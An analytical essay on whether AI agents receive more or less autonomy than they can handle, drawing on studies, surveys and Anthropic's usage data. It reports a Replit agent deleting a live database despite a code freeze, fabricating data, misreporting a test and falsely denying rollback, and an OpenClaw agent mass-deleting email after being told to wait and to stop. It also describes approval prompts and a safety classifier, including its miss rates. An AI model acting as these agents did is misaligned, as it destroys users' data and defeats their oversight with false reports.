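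But code is also easy to check, which makes the example ambiguous. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Amodei, too, told Patel that he was most confident about tasks that people can verify and less sure about writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery. Easy checking therefore makes agents more reliable at code. It also makes them easier to supervise, and a firm that can catch most errors at little cost has reason to use an agent even if it is not very reliable. We would therefore expect fast uptake in coding whether reliability or ease of supervision sets the pace.

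Patel also pointed out that a codebase records much of what a new employee would otherwise spend months learning, so an agent can learn it by reading. He doubted that many other occupations have anything similar.

Separating the effect of reliability from that of ease of checking would require work that agents do dependably but that is slow for people to check. Spreadsheet analysis would make a cleaner test than law or medicine, because few rules restrict who may do it, and checking a total can take nearly as long as working it out. But agents aren't yet dependable enough at it for this test. The best reported model gets only five questions in eight right every time, so we should expect firms to keep checking its figures under either view.

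## How strong is the case that institutions set the pace?

Firms may also keep checking agents' work for reasons that better models would not remove. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect slow change however fast AI improves, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it affects how people work.

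| Stage | What happens | An airline's refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that make AI more capable | A laboratory trains a better language model |
| Innovation | Companies build products on those methods | A software firm builds a refund agent on the model |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use the product | One airline switches the agent on |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, norms and laws adapt | Other airlines follow, and auditors change what they require |

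Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit. The limits on the last two stages come from people, who need time to learn what a product is good for, and from organisations and laws that developed before the product existed.

### Caution in high-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on safety starts with a list of about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave and help decide what happens to them, such as tools that estimate the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. Few use more complex machine learning, and none uses a transformer, the design behind language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because developers can't easily foresee how a complex model will behave in conditions they didn't test.

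They illustrate the danger with a tool from Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals. The tool was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been "predicting" cases that doctors were already treating.

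Neither example is strong evidence that institutions hold back systems that work. Hospitals used Epic's tool even though it was unreliable, so if anything they were not cautious enough. Agencies may stick with regression because complex models predict a person's future little better than simple ones, in which case they lose very little. Both examples fit the earlier calculation that a firm should demand more reliability when mistakes cause larger losses, which people who hold the capability view also accept.

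### Factory electrification

Their argument about organisations is stronger. Its main example is the economic historian Paul David's account of how factories adopted electric power. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from a central engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else gained little. Electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

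The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line. Firms in many industries had to work out by trial and error how to organise and control production in the new buildings. Workers got more freedom in how they did their jobs, so firms also had to hire and train differently.

An airline that gives its agent a clerk's place in the old approval chain is much like the owner who only replaced the engine. To gain more, it would have to decide which refunds need no approval, learn what its clerks know that nobody has written down, and give those clerks other work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each organisation to do much of this learning separately, because a firm's unwritten knowledge doesn't transfer and privacy concerns discourage firms from sharing data.

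The analogy with electrification is limited because factory owners did not distrust electricity. They were right to expect little from it until they changed the building, so electrification is good evidence that reorganising takes a long time but poor evidence that people refuse to let a machine decide. Factory owners also had to put up new buildings, while an airline can change an approval rule in an afternoon.

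Rules that many parties share are harder to change. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They think people's habits change slowly but predictably, while reform of such institutions is much less certain.

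### What happens when code outruns reviewers

Programming is a good test of the argument, because agents do it well and few laws restrict who may do it. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and answering for it. Agents have reduced the work of execution. Narayanan and Kapoor think the other two parts will resist automation, because somebody has to weigh what users and managers want and somebody has to be accountable. They cite a review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If agents made coding instantaneous and nothing else changed, those developers could finish between 10% and 160% more work.

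Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of which AI tools they used. The number of saved changes rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps and no rise in total use.

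They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which makes each a poor replacement for the other. A simple production function with that elasticity is *Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. But the estimate describes current practice and doesn't show whether releases still need people because agents can't do the remaining work or because firms won't let them.

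The same limit applies to checking. In the airline example, checking a claim costs a fifth as much as settling it. If it also takes a fifth of the time, an employee who only checks claims can handle five times as many as before. Beyond that point, a faster agent only lengthens the queue, and the airline has to hire more reviewers, make passengers wait, check less carefully or stop checking some claims.

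*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software firm that faced this choice. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before somebody merges it. The firm did not reach the target until the tenth month.

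| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that the firm labels as AI-authored | almost none | about 90% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Given the shares in the table, the number of pull requests that drew a written comment from a reviewer rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

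These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human attention becomes the scarce resource, but they count against the idea that people will therefore keep control. The firm moved much of the checking to software rather than limit its agents to what its staff could check, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically. Human review had held agents back for months at most. The calculation in the earlier section explains why a shortage of reviewers is a reason to grant more autonomy. If the shortage raises what a check costs the airline from $20 to $40, the reliability at which it should stop checking falls from 97.5% to 95%.

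He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though that measure misses defects that take a long time to appear. They regard the firm, which set no limits on what staff could spend on the tools, as close to a best case for AI, so other firms will probably move more slowly.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these contributors are.

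Review also becomes a bottleneck partly because agents write worse code than reviewers want. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. More reliable agents would ease that part of the problem even if firms changed nothing else. He and colleagues found no extra rounds of revision at their firm, where the shortage of reviewers seems to have mattered more.

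Office workers outside programming report similar burdens. The Los Angeles Times article *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers by an institute sponsored by the AI company Glean. Workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, that they spent more than six hours checking, fixing and rerunning its output, and that more than a third of their AI sessions failed outright. Three-quarters reported being more productive, but only 13% of organisations reported significant business gains. Since much of the checking time goes on repairing failures, the survey is evidence for both views.

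### Ways around the limit

Firms can use AI to check AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed developers, found that 79% of respondents used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing, and that between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. The interviews suggest that the growing volume of code pushes teams towards AI reviewers. If an AI reviewer catches most errors cheaply, a firm can drop human review long before the coding agent is dependable. But a reviewer that runs on the same model as the coding agent may miss the same mistakes, and researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

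Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a person still has to be accountable, and they also expect markets to punish firms that lose control of their systems. But accountability doesn't require a person to look at every item. A carmaker can take responsibility for millions of welds that no employee has examined because it knows how often its machines fail. Firms could treat code the same way once they had similar failure rates for agents. Accountability is therefore a better reason to keep people in charge of the process than to have them check each step.

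Another way around slow organisations is to start new ones. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Demirer and his colleagues attribute their results mainly to organisations and markets that are not yet set up to benefit from AI. It adds that in past technological revolutions the large productivity gains came from new firms and new processes. Demirer and his colleagues found a hint of this inside one company, where AI raised output by 44% in code repositories begun since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

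If new firms can bypass old ones, the slowest organisations don't set the pace. An airline with a cautious audit department would lose passengers to one that built its refund desk around agents. New firms should bypass old ones first in software, where starting a firm is cheap. The marketplace data show little sign of this so far, since the new apps have not increased total use. Narayanan and Kapoor mention investors who buy dental and accounting practices to rebuild them around AI, and say it is too early to tell whether this is more than hype.

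Optimists also point out that people have taken up generative AI faster than earlier technologies. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chatbots cost much less than computers did, and that people used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours in August 2024. They add in their 2025 guide that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose such a model on any given day.

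Those figures are old, and the AI-authored share of code at He and colleagues' firm went from almost nothing to about 90% in roughly a year. The reply no longer works, at least for programming. For most other work, both sides' numbers are weak evidence about autonomy, because someone can adopt AI without delegating anything to it, for example by asking a chatbot a question every day.

### Which predictions events have tested

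Narayanan and Kapoor made few dated predictions. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025", which was already wrong for programmers by the spring of 2026. Their 2025 essay also described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. Coding activity has since risen too much for that description to fit, though a 30% rise in releases is closer to modest.

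Their prediction about layoffs has held up better. They expected no sudden economic shock when models crossed a threshold of ability, and in their 2026 essay they looked for one in software. New York State asks firms that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year without ticking it. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it. If the filings are accurate, AI affected 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. However, steady employment is weak evidence about autonomy, because a firm can let its agents work unchecked and give its engineers other work.

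Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction is narrow, so an AI that beat skilled debaters would weaken the idea behind it without refuting the prediction itself. Both predictions concern ability and have little bearing on whether an airline will let an agent pay refunds.

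The argument that institutions set the pace has not yet faced its most important test. Narayanan and Kapoor are developing tests meant to give early warning when agents become capable enough to transform a field, and they accept that crossing such thresholds would make their claims about institutions harder to defend. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) repeated that the argument holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs, and added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR found that AI assistance has sped up progress at Anthropic, which is a step toward such a break, although researchers there remain in control.

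In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades. But he has conceded a good deal about which work agents will do. Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026) quotes a passage from the interview in which he predicts that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, because they won't trust AI with "unknown unknowns". Most refund claims can be specified precisely, so he and Patel could agree that an agent will settle them but disagree about how many years the airline will need to stop approving each one.

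## Do people give agents less autonomy than agents can handle?

If institutions change more slowly than models improve, we would expect agents to already have less autonomy than they can handle. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed to have found such a gap in records of how people use Claude. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains if customers decide they have been too cautious. The Decoder noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar argument, and they have the same interest. But the companies that sell agents are also best placed to see what people do with them.

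### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic used data from Claude Code and from its public API, through which other companies build Claude into their products. Claude Code gave it complete sessions, so it could time each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The API covers many more kinds of work, but there Anthropic could see only single tool calls, such as one edit to a file or one email. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude judge how risky each was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

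The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that length hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

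On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic checked by hand and found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. The sample counts individual actions, so an agent that edits a thousand files counts a thousand times as much as one that sends a single email.

Anthropic inferred a deployment overhang from the long turns and the internal sessions. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, so existing models could presumably have run that long sooner. In the internal sessions, staff were intervening less and getting better results. Anthropic also compared METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes.

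### Whether the figures show an overhang

The comparison with METR is the weakest part of the argument, because a time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, while turn length measures how long Claude runs. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it does about five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn, and the gap disappears. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still takes them to suggest that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. Five hours would be too high a ceiling anyway, because Claude fails half the tasks of that length. The models compared earlier had 80% horizons about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, so Opus 4.5 probably succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of an hour or less.

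The short median turn doesn't show that people are holding back either. Someone who asks Claude to rename a variable gets a turn of a few seconds, however much they trust it. A long turn also doesn't mean that nobody reviews the result, because a developer can let Claude run for 45 minutes and then read every line before using any of it.

Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new users used the product differently and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If a change in who uses the product can shorten the longest turns, an earlier change could have lengthened them without any individual user becoming more trusting.

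The best test would be whether long turns succeed as often as shorter ones on similar work. If users let the same model run twice as long and its work was just as good, their earlier caution was unnecessary. Anthropic's argument doesn't rest on such a comparison. In its internal figures, success rates rose as interventions fell, which is what the capability view predicts, so the figures leave open whether people had been intervening more than they needed to.

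Anthropic's data on why turns end are also evidence against a large gap between the autonomy agents can handle and the autonomy people give them. Claude stopped itself most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). Fewer than a quarter of its stops were about access or permission, with 12% to ask for missing credentials and 11% to ask for approval. In most of the others, Claude lacked information about what the user wanted or how the software was behaving, and broader permissions would not have provided it.

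The strongest evidence that people give agents less autonomy than they can handle comes from experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so they seem to have kept watching. If experienced users can supervise Claude this way, many beginners are probably approving steps that don't need approval. But people who had bad results are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so those who do may be the ones whose work suits the agent.

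### Later evidence from Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measured autonomy instead by who makes the decisions, using about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry them out.

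Claude did more on its own when the user had more expertise in the task, which Claude rated from the transcript on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. Much of that difference came from the kind of work and other factors. After adjusting for them, Anthropic found about 9% more actions for each step up the scale, or roughly 40% more for an expert than for a novice.

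Experts also got better results. Novices' sessions reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. So what an agent can handle depends partly on who instructs it. An airline whose managers write vague instructions may have good reason to supervise its agent more closely than a competitor using the same model.

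The work also changed during those seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. This makes it harder to infer a trend in trust from turn length. The study also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity and which probably includes much of the least supervised work.

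Product settings explain some of the caution in the February figures, because Claude Code then asked for approval of every action by default. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that from 14 August new sessions on individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. Users had been approving 97% of requests. Anthropic gave the agent more autonomy by changing a setting, without waiting for a new model, but only after months of testing the classifier, so the change also depended on evidence of reliability.

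### What firms say they allow

Firms outside the AI industry report more restraint, and it grew between two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat, described in Plumb (2026), *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The surveys asked whether firms let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. Among firms that deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this or were building toward it within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

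The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms that deploy such agents. They were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month's survey had a separate group of respondents. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53% of August's group, up from 44%, but the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell among them too, from 88% to 61%. The surveys are decent evidence that opinion shifted among VentureBeat's audience, but weak evidence about firms in general.

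Plans seem to have changed more than practice. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published in July, found that 34% of 157 firms allowed unreviewed changes for low-risk agents and 33% were working toward it. Those percentages probably include firms with no autonomous agents. On the same basis, the August figures were 27% and 20%, so about two-thirds of the combined fall was in plans, which firms can abandon quickly.

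Agents presumably did not get worse between July and August, so the fall looks like a loss of willingness. Firms may have become less willing because they learned that agents were less reliable than they had thought. In August, 61% of firms that test agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then failed customers within the past year. Plumb cautions that the surveys don't establish why firms became more cautious.

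Large companies that trade in goods are stricter still. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) surveyed 60 technology executives in May at American firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up, and no firm fully allowed them to act autonomously. Still, the wholesalers used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey and were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their goal for the next five years.

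The results of surveys paid for by software vendors vary widely with the question. Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, reports that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems if the right safeguards were in place. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports that 90% of IT decision-makers trust, or would trust, agents' work. But Express Computer's *86% of enterprises have deployed AI agents; but just 34% trust them* reports that in a survey for Boomi, another software firm, only 34% trusted the actions their agents were taking. Respondents asked about "the right safeguards" could imagine whatever safeguards would satisfy them, including human approval. The Boomi result is more informative because it concerns agents already at work, though Boomi sells the integration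 software that the survey recommends.

Teams' reasons for limiting agents are more useful than percentages for choosing between the two views, and teams that build agents mainly cite reliability. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) summarises research led by Melissa Pan, which surveyed over 300 teams with agents in use and found that 68% of the agents took fewer than ten steps before they needed a person. The teams' biggest difficulty was making sure the agents' work was correct, so they built simpler agents. The short runs therefore reflect the teams' judgement of what agents could handle in 2025, which a better model might change.

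### What individuals say they would delegate

Wheeler and colleagues came closer to isolating willingness in a survey they ran between April and July 2026, by asking people how much of a task they would want an AI to do *if it could do all of it*. Each respondent answered for nine scenarios. They chose the entire task in 15.0% of answers, none of it in 16.0%, and "a moderate amount" or "a lot" in about half. For communication tasks, they chose the entire task in 25.3% of answers. For mental health and emotional support, they chose the entire task in 10.0% of answers and none of it in 31.8%.

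These answers support the willingness view, since people held back from delegating even when asked to assume that the AI could do the job. But respondents probably still imagined an agent that could fail. They rated their trust in the AI agent at 3.02 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.41 for a human worker, and trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much they would delegate. Everyone in the sample had used AI before, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so the general public may be less willing to delegate.

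Respondents who wanted some automation described how the AI should do the task. In 8.8% of usable answers, they explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person, while in 48.0% they asked the AI to carry out the work itself. The question didn't prompt them to think about oversight, so 8.8% probably understates how many would want it.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers similar questions about 844 tasks from their own occupations, and had 52 AI experts rate what agents could do. Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free time for more valuable work. In 45.2% of occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent. Wheeler and colleagues summarise the results as showing that, for nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought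 necessary.

That result may not measure an overhang, because the survey's wording is ambiguous. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and treated the answer as the level of involvement workers wanted. A worker who said an accounting task needed close collaboration may have been judging the agent's ability rather than expressing a wish for control. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately. Among the 28% of workers who voiced worries about AI, the most common worry was that it was inaccurate or unreliable (45%), ahead of losing their jobs (23%). The workers answered between January and May 2025, so they were judging much weaker agents than today's.

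### What people say and what they do

What people say about AI is a poor guide to how much they use it. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations most eager for automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Claude's chatbot in late 2024 and early 2025. Some of these occupations may employ few people, but the figure is a reason to doubt that wanting automation quickly leads to using it. By contrast, 86% of firms in the Boomi survey had moved beyond pilot projects, although only a third trusted their agents' actions.

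People who say they want the final say may also not use it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) described an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. For choices with more than one reasonable answer, Anthropic randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If each choice had been between two equally attractive options, analysts deciding for themselves would have matched the agent only about half the time.

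Taking advice on a close call is reasonable, since either option may be fine. But when Claude Code stops itself, it is most often to offer a choice between approaches, which looks like human control even if the user just accepts the suggestion. If Claude Code's users behave like the analysts in the experiment, Claude has real authority over some of the 70% of planning decisions that the June study attributes to people.

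## Do people give agents more autonomy than agents can handle?

Requiring human approval limits an agent only if people sometimes withhold it. Claude Code users approve nearly all the permission prompts that appear before Claude runs a command or edits a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% by August.

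Users who approve almost every request may still be reviewing them carefully. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, an attentive user would approve those 97. Anthropic accepts that most requests probably concern routine commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python script allows almost anything, because a script can delete files as easily as a direct command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Some of those users may have run Claude in an isolated environment where it could do little damage, the only setting where Anthropic advises skipping the prompts. Anthropic doesn't estimate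 how many did.

### How well people check

Anthropic also tested how well approval prompts stop dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

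The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so having similar people review commands after the check would have added very little.

The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and people are probably more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and dangerous commands in real work are often harder to spot. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, since the testers had nothing at stake at the start either. Anthropic also has an interest in the findings because it gains when customers leave its agents running for longer.

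Anthropic found a similar weakness in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they did. Still, some users who approved actions by hand let through harm they hadn't asked for.

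In the airline example, a $20 review of each claim was worthwhile only if it caught at least 24% of errors. Clicking "approve" costs far less than $20, but it also does little good if real users catch as few errors as the testers did. Claude then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over most of its actions, while the user keeps the formal right to refuse. Someone who switches the prompts off after months of approving without reading gives up less control than it seems.

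### How automatic approval became the default

Anthropic responded with auto mode, which it made the default on individual and team plans in August. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project folder without approval, because users can undo edits through version control. A classifier, run as a separate model call, judges most other actions. It receives the user's messages and Claude's commands but none of Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision. When it blocks an action, Claude tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

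Anthropic had been more cautious in March, when its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. At that time the classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

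By August, Anthropic had more tests to rely on, including one in which Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions. The share of these actions that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also had evidence that few people reviewed carefully, so the classifier now had to match only the average user instead of a careful reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

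Customers on enterprise plans, and those who use Claude through the API or another company's cloud, still had to opt in. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change and planned to switch these customers over within about a month. On 22 October it was still promising to email enterprise administrators before the switch. This modestly supports the view that human willingness limits autonomy. The vendor waits when someone is responsible for other people's use of the agent, though the wait seems to last months rather than decades.

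The new default also gives more autonomy to the agents of people who were checking them, and may leave the least supervised agents as they were. A user who read every prompt and never touched the settings now has an agent that asks less often, while a user who had already chosen a different default, including no prompts at all, gets at most a one-time offer to switch.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried building an app with the agent of Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows the experiment through his posts. He had a prototype within hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, although he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan in three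 and a half days.

The next day he complained that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and reports, and misreporting a test. According to Tom's Hardware, he still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day. On the ninth, he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters.

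Lemkin was wrong about three things. He thought the agent would obey the freeze, but the freeze was only an instruction in the chat, which Replit's software did not enforce. He also assumed that the app's test and live versions used separate databases. SaaStr admits it never occurred to them that the two shared one. Finally, he at first believed the agent when it told him that he could not restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covers database changes. The feature worked when he tried it. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he later learned.

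The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many reports repeated this. Its false claim about the rollback is a good reason not to rely on its account of its own behaviour.

Replit responded by separating test and live databases automatically, making it easier to restore data, and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Most of these changes limit what the agent can affect, which Feng and colleagues would call its agency. They reduce the risk of letting the agent work unsupervised, but don't require users to supervise it more.

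### The emptied inbox

Summer Yue had more reason than Lemkin to know the limits of agents. She is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, so her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in another inbox and to do nothing until she said so, but it began deleting messages in bulk.

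She was away from the computer, so she used her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times in different words. It continued until she ran to the computer and shut down the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

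Yue believed the agent would wait for her approval because it had done so for weeks on a small test inbox. She thinks the real inbox was too large for the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, and that her instruction was lost when OpenClaw condensed the earlier conversation to make room. She was not sure of this, and thought she might also have missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she tried to remove them all from the agent's files. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*). Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

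She may also have misunderstood how to stop the agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, other users told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by sending "stop" on its own. Her messages contained the word, but never by itself.

Yue and Lemkin both asked for human review before the agent acted, so neither meant to give it the autonomy it used. Their mistake was to rely on a request in the chat to stop the agent. People can therefore give an agent more autonomy than they are willing to, when they think they have kept a veto but the software doesn't provide one.

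### Misuse and disuse

Researchers studied these mistakes in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect or underuse of it *disuse*. An airline employee who confirms every refund without looking is misusing the agent, while one who redoes every claim by hand because the agent once made a bad mistake is disusing it. Parasuraman and Riley found that trust, workload and risk can all affect how much people use automation, but that people differ too much for anyone to easily predict their use.

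They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is, so most alarms are false and people learn to ignore them. A permission prompt for every action is an extreme case of this. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, Anthropic's error rates from March give the following results for 100,000 actions.

| What raises the alarm | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms that are real |
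|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The classifier's fast first stage alone | 93 | about 8,500 | 1 in 92 |
| Both stages of the classifier | 83 | about 400 | 1 in 6 |

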